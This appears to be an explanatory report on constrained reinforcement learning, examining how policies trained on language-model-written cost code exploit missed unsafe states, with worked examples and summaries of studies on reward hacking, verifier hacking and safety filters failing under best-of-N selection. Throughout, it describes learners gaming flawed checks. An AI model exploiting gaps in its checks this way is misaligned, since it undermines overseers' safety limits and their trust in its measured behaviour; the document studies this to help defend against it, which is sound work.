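# How constrained learners exploit gaps in cost code written by language models

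## How does a written rule become a cost function that a learner must obey?

Constrained reinforcement learning trains software agents to pursue a goal while respecting a limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward and learns by trial and error which behaviour collects the most of it. The constrained version adds a second number, the cost, which rises when the agent does something it should not, and requires the agent to keep the total cost under a fixed limit.

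Writing the function that computes the cost is often the hard part. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that many real constraints are difficult to state as mathematical functions. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, give driving as an example. Travel time is easy to score, but a cost function for safe driving would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtakes and every other hazard on the road. Since 2024, researchers have begun using language models to write these functions. The model is given the rule in plain English and writes a short program, the cost code, which takes a description of the agent's state and returns a cost, usually 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe. The learner then trains against the program, without access to the rule itself.

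A simulated walking robot shows how small the difference between the two can be. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, asked a language model for cost code for Walker2d, a two-legged robot that earns more reward the faster it moves. Their rule was that the robot is unsafe when its velocity exceeds 2.3415. The prompt explained the 17 numbers in the robot's observation and asked for a slightly conservative function, one that also flags states close to a violation. In condensed form, the model's first answer was this:

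```python
def get_cost(observation):
    speed = abs(observation[8])   # forward velocity of the torso
    limit = 0.95 * 2.3415         # 5% safety margin: about 2.224
    return 1 if speed >= limit else 0
```

This code is a sound reading of the rule. It picks the right number out of the 17, and its safety margin makes it also flag speeds slightly below the limit. Xue and colleagues then ran it on 100 recorded states that they knew to be unsafe, and it returned 1 for 98 and 0 for the other two. In those two states, the velocity reading must have been below 2.224, although the robot had exceeded the limit of 2.3415. This can happen because the observation holds the velocity at the end of a simulation step, and the robot can move faster during the step. A learner trained on this code would not be penalized for entering either state.

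### Reward, cost and budget

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, which Anwar and colleagues take from Eitan Altman's work of 1999. It starts with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each action in each state, and training means searching for a good policy. Altman's version adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a cost budget $d$. The learner has to solve

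$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the episodes that the policy produces, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

Papers differ on whether to discount the cost. Anwar and colleagues discount it in the same way as the reward. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) leaves it undiscounted, as in the formula above. With a discount of 0.99, a violation at step 500 would weigh less than a hundredth as much as one at the start. Leaving the cost undiscounted makes the budget easier to read, because every violation counts the same and $d$ is the number of violations allowed per episode. In one of the paper's test beds, teams of agents fight StarCraft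 battles and the cost counts the units they lose, so a budget of 4 allows four lost units per battle.

The budget of four units is an average over battles, so a policy that loses nobody in half of its battles and eight units in the other half also meets it. Only a budget of zero rules out this kind of averaging. Anwar and colleagues call a positive budget a soft constraint and a zero budget a hard one, because with a zero budget the policy may never enter a state that carries a cost.

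Many algorithms enforce the budget by putting a price on cost. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a method for teams of agents, gives the standard form, in which $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy:

$$\max_{\theta}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_R(\theta)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\theta)-d\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price per unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

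$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. If the policy overspends, the price goes up, and if it underspends, the price comes down, though never below zero.

Suppose the budget is 10, the step size is 0.01 and the current policy incurs a cost of 30 per episode. Each update then adds 0.2 to the penalty per unit of cost, which starts at zero. At first, a shortcut that earns one extra unit of reward and incurs one unit of cost is worth taking. After six updates the penalty is 1.2, so the shortcut loses more than it gains and the policy drops it. Once the policy has dropped enough shortcuts to bring its cost below 10, the penalty starts to fall.

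Shmueli and Shperberg work out where this process can settle, though they do not claim that training always gets there. At any such point, the policy is within its budget, and either the weight on cost (the Lagrange multiplier) is zero or the policy's measured cost equals the budget. If a learner's measured cost stays under budget without any penalty, the weight ends up at zero and the learner is an ordinary reward maximiser.

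The weight on cost is hard to set in practice. In one of Shmueli and Shperberg's robot tasks, it rose too slowly to keep cost within a tight limit. In a StarCraft test, they fixed it at five times the level at which cost and reward count equally, and the agents avoided combat and won no battles.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) treats penalty methods as one broad class and describes Constrained Policy Optimization, a 2017 algorithm, as an improvement that tries to keep every policy update safe. Choosing between them makes little difference to the problem of faulty cost code, because both kinds of algorithm take the cost function as given and have no other information about what the rule's writer meant.

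### True cost and coded cost

Two quantities therefore need separate names. The true cost of a state is the cost that the author of the rule would assign with full knowledge of that state. The coded cost is the number that the cost code returns. For a cost that is either 0 or 1, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Code returns 1 | Code returns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **State is unsafe** | Hit | Miss |
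| **State is safe** | False alarm | Correct pass |

The two unflagged walker states were misses. The function also produces false alarms, because its margin flags a robot moving steadily at 2.3, which the rule permits.

A little arithmetic connects these outcomes to the budget. True cost minus coded cost is 1 at a miss, −1 at a false alarm and 0 everywhere else. Added up over an episode and averaged,

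$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi)=J_{\text{coded}}(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{misses}]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{false alarms}].$$

The learner controls only the first term on the right. If the code never misses a violation, true cost cannot exceed coded cost, so a policy that keeps coded cost within the budget also keeps true cost within it. Chirra and colleagues prove a similar result for costs inferred from feedback. In their method, an evaluator marks a stretch of behaviour unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. Unsafe states are therefore always labelled correctly, while a safe state can be wrongly labelled unsafe if it appears in the same stretch as an unsafe one. Provided that the feedback covers every state, the inferred cost is an upper bound on the true cost, so any policy that is safe under the inferred cost is also safe under the true cost.

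Misses remove that guarantee. If the budget and the coded cost are both zero, the true cost is the number of missed states the policy visits, which could be none or hundreds. Misses and false alarms can also cancel out. The code gives the right total for a policy that passes through five missed states and five false alarms per episode, so a plausible total is weak evidence that the code is sound. The formula also averages over the states that a particular policy visits. Finding two misses in 100 recorded states therefore doesn't establish the miss rate for a policy trained on the code, which may visit quite different states.

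### Why a false alarm shows and a miss does not

False alarms tend to be easy to notice. Suppose the walker code had flagged every speed above 1.2. The robot would have to move slowly to stay within budget, and its reward would fall far below what engineers expect of a walker. If it kept walking normally, the coded cost would stay high and the multiplier would keep climbing. Either way, someone with some idea of what reward to expect could spot an odd number in the log, look into it, and find that the code had flagged a plainly harmless state.

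When the cost code misses a dangerous state, nothing in the training log looks unusual, because the log holds only the reward, the coded cost and the multiplier. Suppose two simulators are identical except that a certain state is harmless in the first and dangerous in the second, and both use the same cost code, which returns 0 for that state. Training runs started from the same random seed would produce identical logs, so no analysis of the logs could tell the two simulators apart. The exception is harm that also interferes with the task. If a robot falls over, it stops earning reward, and the log would show that. But a robot that goes slightly too fast earns more reward, so its log would show no sign of a problem.

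Shmueli and Shperberg give an example with two actions and a cost budget of zero. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the unsafe action has reward 1 and true cost 1. Their agents train inside a learned simulator, which in this example has no data on the unsafe event and so predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. At any finite penalty weight, the unsafe action then scores 1 and the safe action 0, so the policy picks the unsafe one. But their method sets the penalty weight from cost measured in the real environment, so the weight rises at every update without limit. The policy stays unsafe, but a log of the weight would show that something is wrong.

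Cost code usually removes that warning too. If the code is the only source of cost, it supplies both the signal that trains the policy and the measurement that sets the penalty weight. In the two-action example, both would be zero, so the weight would stay at zero and the log would show full reward and no violations.

### The first cost functions from a language model

The two main ways to turn a written rule into a cost are to train a model that predicts violations, as *From Text to Trajectory* (2024) does, and to generate code. Code generation appears to begin with *E2CFD* (2024), by Wang, Ma and colleagues, who believed their work was the first to use a language model for cost design in safe reinforcement learning. The most similar system was Eureka, in which a language model writes reward functions for robots after reading the simulator's source code. E2CFD gives its language model less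 information than Eureka does.

The prompt contains a task description covering the environment and the goal, a safety requirement that specifies what to avoid and how strictly, and the original reward and cost functions, which show the model the coding style and variable names. The model then writes several candidate cost functions, and the researchers add some rough ones of their own so that the pool does not depend entirely on the model.

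Each candidate then goes through a syntax test, which removes code that does not compile, and a review by a person, who rejects functions that plainly conflict with the requirement. These checks are good at catching broken code and contradictions but much less suited to catching omissions, because a function that omits a hazard still compiles and contains nothing objectionable. Neither check runs the function on a state already known to be unsafe. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the language model often fails to account for every requirement when prompts are incomplete.

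The surviving candidates compete. The system trains an agent briefly with each one, stops early, and evaluates how the agent behaves. It then turns these evaluations into scores using a scoring function, which a language model also writes from the task description and the safety requirement. After normalising the scores $s_i$, the system uses them as weights and adds up the candidates $f_i$:

$$f^{w}=\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\, f_i .$$

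It trains an agent with the combined function, keeps that function if it beats the best so far, and shows the best one to the language model as the starting point for the next round.

In this design, if the candidates return 0 or 1 and have positive weights, the sum is zero only where every candidate returns zero, so one candidate can penalize a hazard that the others miss. But if that candidate has a weight of 0.1, the penalty is only a tenth of the full amount, and a modest reward may outweigh it. The scoring function can also miss a hazard, in which case it gives good scores to candidates that miss it too. If the scoring function and the candidates come from the same description of the task, they may well miss the same hazards.

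E2CFD also uses the cost differently from the budgeted problem above. Wang and colleagues add the generated function to the reward as a penalty and train with a standard algorithm. Their problem definition and one example of a scoring rule include a budget, but the training uses neither a budget nor a multiplier. The generated function must also get the size of the penalty right. If the penalty is too small, the agent will walk through a hazard that the code has correctly flagged.

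*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses the same penalty form with a hand-written cost, in a world small enough to check completely. A cleaning robot earns reward when its sensor stops detecting dirt, which happens if the robot delivers the dirt to a bin, covers it with a rug, or picks it up and never delivers it. The cost is one unit for each piece of dirt that the robot covers or is still carrying at the end, with a fixed penalty weight of 2. Osei proves that the gain in sensor reward always equals the number of genuine deliveries plus the cost, so the cost has no misses or false alarms for these tricks. The proof relies on there being only three ways for dirt that leaves the sensor's view to end up.

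An agent trained without the penalty covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none. A second agent, trained with the penalty, covered none and delivered two of the four. Some of that improvement may be due to the second agent's longer training and its use of demonstrations of honest cleaning. It also finished its final run with one undelivered piece of dirt and a cost of 1. Even with a flawless cost function, a fixed penalty discourages violations but doesn't limit how many the agent can commit.

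Wang and colleagues tested E2CFD on one navigation task from Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated safety problems. A point-shaped robot starts at a random position and has to reach a goal while avoiding fixed hazards. They trained each agent for a million steps with each of three random seeds. PPO, a common algorithm that they trained without a safety constraint, entered hazards 0.220 times per episode. The four versions of E2CFD had rates of 0.000, 0.013, 0.023 and 0.039. PPO and three of these versions reached the goal every time, but the version with the 0.013 rate finished only 86.7% of its tasks. Training E2CFD took between 1.08 and 1.79 times as long as training PPO.

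The improvement is large, and it measures true cost because it counts real entries into hazards. Wang and colleagues also report lower costs than five established constrained algorithms on the same task with a conventional budget. But a single map with fixed hazards and one kind of danger is about the easiest case for generated code, because the prompt can describe everything that matters, which leaves little for the code to omit. The few remaining entries are also hard to interpret, because the exposure rate is the same whether the code missed a hazard or flagged it with too small a penalty.

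Xue and colleagues generated the walker code for PROCO, a method that again uses a cost of 0 or 1 and a budget of zero. PROCO learns from recorded data with few or no violations. For two of its tasks, they printed the rule, the prompt and every draft of the Python, so anyone can compare the code with the rule line by line.

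## Why does training steer a learner towards unsafe states that the code misses?

A constrained learner ranks its options by net payoff, which is the reward minus the multiplier times the coded cost. An unsafe state that the code misses has no coded cost, so it keeps its full reward however large the multiplier is. If that reward exceeds the net payoff of the safe options, training moves the policy towards the missed state.

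Suppose a delivery robot picks one of three routes in each episode. Its cost budget is 0.1, so it may take a route with a coded cost of 1 in one episode out of ten.

| Route | Reward | Coded cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Flagged hazard | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Missed hazard | 9 | 0 | 1 |

Training starts with the multiplier at zero, so the flagged hazard has the highest payoff. Taking it every time incurs ten times the budgeted cost, so the multiplier climbs. With correct code, the payoffs of both hazards would fall together, and the multiplier would have to reach 4 before the safe route matched the flagged hazard, because 10 − 4 = 6. The robot would then take the flagged hazard in 10% of episodes and the safe route in the rest, for an average reward of 6.4 and a true cost of 0.1.

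With the faulty code, the penalty stops rising at 1. The flagged hazard is then worth 9 after the penalty, the same as the missed hazard, so the robot can get back within budget by switching to the missed one. The best policy under this code goes through the flagged hazard in 10% of episodes and the missed hazard in the other 90%. It earns an average of 9.1 at a coded cost of 0.1, which is exactly the budget. Its true cost is 1.0, because every episode goes through a hazard.

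A tighter budget would not help, because the budget here only affects which hazard the robot uses. The robot takes the missed hazard every time with a budget of zero and the flagged hazard every time with no constraint, and the true cost is 1.0 in both cases.

The coding error causes harm only if the missed hazard gives more reward than the safe route. If the hazard's reward were 6.01, the best policy would still take it 90% of the time. If it were 5, the safe route would be better, and the robot would behave exactly as it does under correct code, with a reward of 6.4 and a true cost of 0.1.

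### Which misses are worth exploiting?

We can generalise the example with a definition from *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022), which calls a policy "tempting" if it earns more reward than the best policy that satisfies the constraint. Every tempting policy violates the constraint, because no policy that satisfies it can earn more than the best one that does. The paper applies this to attackers who tamper with an agent's observations. An attack that pushes the agent's reward above that of the best safe policy is certain to cause violations, and the higher reward gives no sign of them.

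The same argument applies to cost code that has misses but no false alarms. The best truly safe policy also meets the coded budget, so the best policy under the code earns at least as much. If the policy chosen under the code earns more, it is tempting and must break the true budget. If it earns the same, the truly safe policy is still among the best under the code, and the misses need not cause harm. In the three-route example, the threshold between these cases is a reward of 6.4.

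False alarms change this result. Suppose the missed hazard pays only 5, and the code also wrongly flags the safe route. The missed hazard is now the only route with no coded cost, so the robot takes it 90% of the time and uses its budget on the flagged hazard. The true cost is 1.0 again, but the average reward is just 5.5, which is too low to raise suspicion. The miss was harmless when the rest of the code was correct, but the false alarm makes the robot rely on it to stay within budget. A safety margin deliberately adds false alarms, so in principle it can push a learner towards a hazard that the code misses elsewhere.

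Most tasks take many steps, so the location of the missed states also matters. If the learner can only reach a missed area through a flagged state, it incurs one unit of coded cost on the way in. With a budget of zero, it has to stay out. With a positive budget, it can enter once and collect reward there for the rest of the episode at no further coded cost. If the missed area borders safe states, the learner can enter from them at no coded cost.

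### How selection magnifies a small error rate

The robot example assumes that training has already found all three routes. A real learner has to find them by trying things, and the unsafe behaviour that a good cost function misses might be only a tiny share of what the learner tries. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show how such a small share can come to dominate. They study a simpler procedure than reinforcement learning. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, a safety filter discards those it judges unsafe, a reward model scores the rest, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. They call it "safety hacking" when the system returns a response that passes the filter but is unsafe.

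The failure has two parts, contamination and amplification. Wachi and colleagues use "contamination" to mean that the filter accepts some unsafe responses. This report calls those responses misses, but the paper calls them false positives because it counts passing the filter as the positive result. In amplification, picking the highest-scoring response can return those unsafe responses far more often than the model writes them.

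How much amplification occurs depends on the highest scores in each group. For any score $t$, let $\Psi_A(t)$ be the probability that a single response is safe, passes the filter and scores above $t$. Let $\Psi_B(t)$ be the same probability for an unsafe response. Then

$$\Pr[\text{unsafe response returned}]\;\ge\;\big(1-\Psi_A(t)\big)^N-\big(1-\Psi_A(t)-\Psi_B(t)\big)^N .$$

The right-hand side is the probability that, among $N$ responses, at least one unsafe response scores above $t$ and no safe one does, in which case the system returns an unsafe response. If $t$ is the highest score that any safe, accepted response can reach, $\Psi_A$ is zero and the bound becomes $1-(1-\Psi_B)^N$. If 1% of all responses are unsafe but pass the filter and outscore every safe response, the system returns an unsafe one with probability at least 0.63 at 100 samples and 0.99 at 500.

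The bound depends only on which outputs the filter accepts, so it holds whether the filter is trained or written as code. It also applies to the delivery robot. Suppose that in 1% of episodes an untrained policy enters the hazard that the code misses, and someone records 100 episodes, discards those the code flags and keeps the one with the highest reward. There is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 episodes enters the missed hazard, and such an episode would be kept because it earns a reward of 9, compared with 6 for the safe route.

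A second theorem applies even when unsafe responses don't outscore every safe one. It requires only a score threshold $t_N$, rising with N, that unsafe responses keep passing and safe ones stop passing. Formally, $N\Psi_A(t_N)$ must go to zero while $N\Psi_B(t_N)$ goes to infinity. The probability of returning an unsafe response then goes to 1. One case that satisfies the condition, however rare unsafe responses are, is a reward model whose errors follow a bell curve in both groups but are more spread out for unsafe responses.

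A low average error rate offers little protection. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with two possible responses. The unsafe one appears with probability $\varepsilon$, passes the filter and scores slightly higher than the safe one. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the filter correctly classifies 99.9% of the model's responses. Yet when the highest-scoring response is selected from about 3,000 samples, it is the unsafe one with 95% probability.

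High-scoring safe responses can prevent this. Suppose 5% of responses are safe and score above some threshold, while only 0.01% are unsafe and score above it. The paper's upper bound then implies that the highest-scoring of 100 responses is unsafe less than 2% of the time.

#### The experiments

A simulation tests the theory. Each candidate has a 0.39 probability of being safe and accepted, a 0.01 probability of being unsafe but accepted, and a 0.60 probability of being correctly rejected. The true reward is 0.8 for safe candidates and 0.2 for unsafe accepted ones. The reward model adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe candidates and 1.0 for unsafe accepted ones, so its estimate for an unsafe candidate is sometimes far too high.

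The returned output was unsafe 2.3% of the time with one candidate and 99.96% of the time with 8,192, while the average true reward fell from about 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random among the accepted candidates kept the unsafe rate close to where it started, so drawing more candidates did not cause the failure by itself. When Wachi and colleagues gave both groups the same spread of error, the unsafe rate fell to zero by 32 candidates. Safe candidates were now selected, even though the 1% of misses remained.

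The researchers then tried real language models. They took 893 prompts from collections designed to elicit harmful answers, using 179 for calibration and 714 for testing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, generated 256 responses to each. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, was the main filter, and ShieldGemma, from Google, was the alternative. Two reward models, Beaver and Skywork, ranked the accepted responses. Labels from a third classifier, part of the HarmBench safety benchmark, served as the ground truth for which responses were unsafe.

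| Filter and reward model | Unsafe, N = 1 | Unsafe, N = 256 | No safe response available, N = 256 | Unsafe response outscored safe ones, N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

The last two columns split the unsafe rate at 256 samples by cause, with small differences due to rounding. With Beaver, nearly all the unsafe responses were chosen over safe ones that had also passed the filter. When Skywork replaced Beaver and nothing else changed, the unsafe rate fell instead of rising. The filter made the same mistakes in both runs, so the difference came entirely from how the reward models ranked the responses.

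These effects are much smaller than in the simulation. A rise from 9.1% to 13.4% is far from certainty, and the true rates are uncertain because HarmBench's classifier also makes mistakes. The Skywork result is the better guide to cost code because it shows that the harm depends on how much reward the missed states give, as well as on the number of misses.

### From picking the best sample to training a policy

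Some of this carries over to reinforcement learning, because the reward in the theorems can be any score that the procedure maximises, accurate or not. The selection pressure is the same whether the reward model overrates an unsafe response, as it may in the language-model experiments, or the hazard actually yields more reward, as it does for the delivery robot. Wachi and colleagues also note that their results cover choosing among whole episodes, provided that a fixed policy generates them independently.

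That proviso excludes training, because every update changes the policy that generates the next episodes. Suppose each update multiplies the odds of a route by $e^{0.1\times\text{net payoff}}$, a common idealisation of policy training. The route through the missed hazard has a payoff 3 higher than the safe route, and neither has a coded cost, so its odds relative to the safe route grow by a factor of $e^{0.3}$, or 1.35, at every update. If it starts out a thousand times rarer, it becomes as likely as the safe route after about 23 updates. Under best-of-N selection, the underlying policy would keep producing the hazardous route at the original rate. Wachi and colleagues suspect that adaptive procedures amplify filter errors more strongly than independent sampling does, but they have not shown it.

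Training can reinforce visits to a missed hazard only after the learner has reached it. If the starting policy reaches the hazard once in 1,000 episodes on average, there is a 37% chance that it never does so in its first 1,000 episodes. A missed state at the end of ten specific turns, each with a one-in-four chance, would come up about once in a million episodes. Best-of-100 selection would almost never find it. A reinforcement learner might find it if every turn along the way brings some extra reward, because training can make the turns likely one after another. Without those intermediate rewards, it would probably never find the state either.

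A recording of ordinary behaviour can look fine even when the trained policy reaches quite different states. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) makes this point about rewards. It builds on a definition under which a substitute reward is acceptable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations a reference policy meets. The two rewards may differ by any amount in other situations, and strong optimisation may lead an agent into exactly those. Keeping the policy close to the reference would limit this.

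How easily a learner can discover a behaviour also matters, apart from the reward it earns. In Osei's cleaning world, the robot can hide dirt under a rug with one action. To clean properly, it must go to the dirt, pick it up, go to the bin and drop it there, and random exploration is unlikely to complete that sequence before the exploration rate falls. Osei therefore supplied 20 demonstration episodes and drew half of every training batch from them. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true performance fell back towards that of the agent trained without a penalty.

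The same could happen with a missed hazard that gives a reward of 5. The best policy takes the safe route, which gives 6, but a learner that finds the hazard early and the safe route late, or never, may settle on the hazard. Comparing rewards shows where ideal training ends up, but real training can stop earlier.

#### Evidence from training on faulty rewards

Direct evidence shows that training steers learners towards errors in a reward. This matters for cost code because missing a hazard has the same effect as setting its reward too high. At a multiplier of 4, correct code would give the missed hazard a net reward of 5, but the faulty code gives it 9, as if its reward were 4 higher.

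Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a setting in which a program, the verifier, can compute the true reward exactly. They then weakened the verifier in seven ways, trained language models on each weakened version, and scored everything the models produced with the exact version. With one of the lenient versions, the training reward ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 on 96 test episodes. The drop is modest and the test set small, but the researchers could measure the gap throughout, which isn't possible in most real systems. They could also predict which kind of failure a run would show by running a short pilot and auditing the verifier alone, including checking whether it tended to score too high or too low.

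*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives the conditions under which following the reward gradient of a fixed, flawed verifier reduces correctness. This happens in simple one-step choice problems and in a language model, where the verifier's reward rises as correctness drops.

Training does not always magnify such errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used two language models as graders during training on medical and science questions, and a panel of stronger graders as the reference. The weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 76–82% of judgments. The reward it gave rose sharply during training, while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. The stronger of the two, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92%, and the reward it gave stayed close to the panel's score. By the panel's standard, 15–21% of the answers to which it newly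 gave credit in medicine were still wrong, as were 19–28% in science. But that share showed no upward trend, so training was not steering the policy towards the grader's errors.

In all these studies the error is in the reward, and none of them has a budget or a multiplier. They show that policy training can amplify errors in a score but may also leave a steady error rate unchanged. They don't show how often either happens when a constrained learner trains with cost code that misses hazards.

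### Does the learner need to know about the gap?

The policy must first enter an unsafe state that the code misses, which can happen by chance during exploration. If that state yields high reward, the updates then make the policy enter it more often. Neither step requires the policy to represent the rule, the code or the difference between them, so the learner can exploit the gap without noticing a flaw in the code or deciding to use it.

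Osei's agent, for example, uses a network with two hidden layers of 128 units. Its input is 126 numbers that encode the grid, the robot's position and whether the robot is carrying dirt. The input contains nothing about what the designer intended. Trained without the penalty, the agent still learned to cover dirt and reached a sensor score of 23 out of 24.

The earlier thought experiment leads to the same conclusion. It compared two simulators, one in which a missed state is harmless and one in which it is dangerous. Training produces the same policy in both, so knowledge of the danger cannot be what draws the policy to that state. A more capable learner that could read the rule might notice the mismatch, but training would steer it towards the state even if it didn't.

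A policy may reach missed states by accident or because training favours them. It is useful for an experiment to separate the two, because they call for different repairs. If the policy visits missed states no more often after training than before, the harm is roughly what the code's error rate would suggest. If training makes those visits much more common, the error rate measured beforehand will be far too low an estimate of the harm. In the experiments by Wachi and colleagues, random choice among accepted responses provides a baseline by showing how often unsafe responses turn up when nothing favours them. For a constrained learner, the baseline could be an early version of the policy.

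### Violations that occur even when the code is right

Constrained learners also break rules that their cost function captures perfectly. One cause is that they tend to underestimate the cost that will follow from an action. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) traces this bias to learners picking the action with the lowest estimated cost.

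A learner that always goes by the lower of two cost estimates will expect too little cost, even if the estimates are correct on average. Suppose two actions both lead to a future cost of 5, and each estimate is independently wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The lower estimate is 4 in three cases out of four and 6 in the other, so its average is 4.5. The error then spreads, because each estimate is used to compute the estimates for earlier states.

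Gao and colleagues checked this in two established constrained algorithms by comparing the estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were consistently too low across several environments. Their remedy, MICE, stores unsafe states the agent visited and adds an extra cost to similar states. In simulated navigation and running tasks, it greatly reduced violations during training while keeping rewards similar to or better than those of the comparison methods.

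A learner can treat a dangerous state as low-cost either because it underestimates the cost or because the code misses the state. When the agent enters a state whose cost it underestimated, the environment reports the correct cost, the log records a violation, and the multiplier rises. If the code misses the state, it returns 0, so the learner has nothing to correct. Better estimation would only make the learner more certain that the missed state has zero cost.

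MICE would not help either, because it adds a state to its memory only when the reported cost is above zero, so it never stores a state that the code misses. Gao and colleagues assume that the environment supplies costs without error, and they acknowledge that real costs may not reflect the true danger of a state. They suggest storing states by their expected total cost instead, which would smooth out random errors. But the code returns 0 for a missed state every time, so averaging would not correct the error.

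### What happens with generated code

No one appears to have published an experiment in which a constrained learner trains on generated code with known misses while the experimenters measure true cost and how often the policy enters the missed states. The closest evidence comes from PROCO, the method of Xue and colleagues that produced the walker code. They trained policies for 17 simulated robot tasks and scored them on the simulator's own cost, which did not depend on the generated code. They also repeated the training with two weaker kinds of cost code, one not tested against recorded states and the other generated without the request for a conservative function.

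| Cost code | Average reward | Average true cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative and tested | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |
| Untested | 0.15 | 1.45 | 8 of 17 |
| Not asked to be conservative | 0.17 | 1.51 | 10 of 17 |

Costs are scaled so that 1 is the highest safe value. With either kind of weaker code, the average true cost more than doubled while the average reward barely changed, so an engineer who looked only at reward would have had little reason to prefer any version. Even so, the weaker code was far better than none. The same learning algorithm without PROCO, trained only on recordings of safe behaviour, had an average true cost of 10.70.

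The experiment can't establish that exploited misses caused the whole increase. PROCO uses a learned simulator to look one step ahead for danger, and the margin in a conservative function brings the danger within that range. Without the margin, the learner may fail to recognise states from which a violation is already unavoidable, and the true cost would then rise even if the code flagged every unsafe state correctly. PROCO also learns from fixed recordings and keeps its policies close to them, so it has less room to discover a gap it can exploit than a learner that explores freely.

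The walker's results fit either explanation. Its average true cost was 0.58 with conservative, tested code, 2.09 with untested code and 2.28 without the request for a margin. The first draft of its code missed two unsafe states, both close to the speed limit, and rewarding the robot for speed encourages it to run near that limit.

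## What goes wrong at thresholds and between checks?

The walker's two misses were close to its speed limit. When a rule contains a number, errors often occur near that number. Code for a top speed or a minimum distance can be right about almost every state and wrong only in a narrow band next to the limit. Reward often pushes the policy into that band, so these errors matter much more than they would if the policy visited states at random.

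Gymnasium's *Walker2D* documentation defines the simulated robot's reward as a fixed bonus for staying upright plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page sets the speed limit at 2.3415 m/s, half the top speed that an agent reached after a million steps of training with PPO. The robot can therefore run at about 4.68 m/s without the limit. The cost is 0 at every speed up to the limit and 1 above it. With a cost budget of zero, the best steady speed is the limit itself, because running more slowly reduces the reward without reducing the cost.

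Suppose the cost code rounds the speed limit up to 2.35. In a test on recorded speeds spread evenly between 0 and 4.68, only about one state in 550 falls between the true limit and the rounded one, so the code scores 99.8%. A policy trained on this code would aim for 2.35, and could exceed the true limit in nearly all of an episode's 1,000 steps while the code records zero cost.

An excess of 0.0085 m/s is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a cost of 0 or 1 counts it the same as running at full speed. *V-OCBF* (2025) writes the walker's rule as the limit minus the current speed, which shows how far the robot's speed is from the limit. Whether a small excess matters depends on the rule. A few millimetres could matter when a blade passes a hand, though they make no difference to a delivery robot passing a wall.

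Reward also pushes learners towards the limit of the overall budget. In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study problems with finitely many states and actions. They prove that if every policy with the highest possible reward exceeds the budget, then every best policy within the budget uses all of it. This is because a policy that used less could mix in a little of the higher-reward behaviour and raise its reward while staying within the limit.

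The theorem describes the ideal solution, but Fan and colleagues note that standard gradient methods often stop short of it. A robot whose speed varies randomly also falls short, because it has to run slightly below the limit to avoid cost. Their algorithm adds a term to each update that raises the cost when the policy is under budget and lowers it when the policy is over. On a navigation task, it earned more reward than the methods they compared it with and stayed closer to the budget. A better optimizer like this would also exploit any error in the cost code more fully.

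### Errors that fit in one line

Some boundary errors come down to a single character. Take a robot on a grid and the rule "do not come within 2 cells of the stove":

```python
return 1 if cells_to_stove < 2 else 0        # should be <= 2
```

This line misses every cell at a distance of exactly 2. The shortest route around the stove that the code allows runs through those cells, so a learner trying to finish quickly will use them. The choice between > and ≥ rarely matters for continuous quantities. The walker benchmark flags speeds above its threshold and the generated code flags speeds at or above its own, but a simulated speed almost never equals a threshold exactly.

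Distances raise a different problem, because the code has to measure them to something:

```python
return 1 if distance_to_pillar < 0.05 else 0     # measured to the pillar's centre
```

If the pillar has a radius of 0.3 m, the robot hits it before this line can return 1. The right reference point can also vary within one task. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) describes a benchmark in which the robot incurs a cost when it touches a pillar or enters a hazard area.

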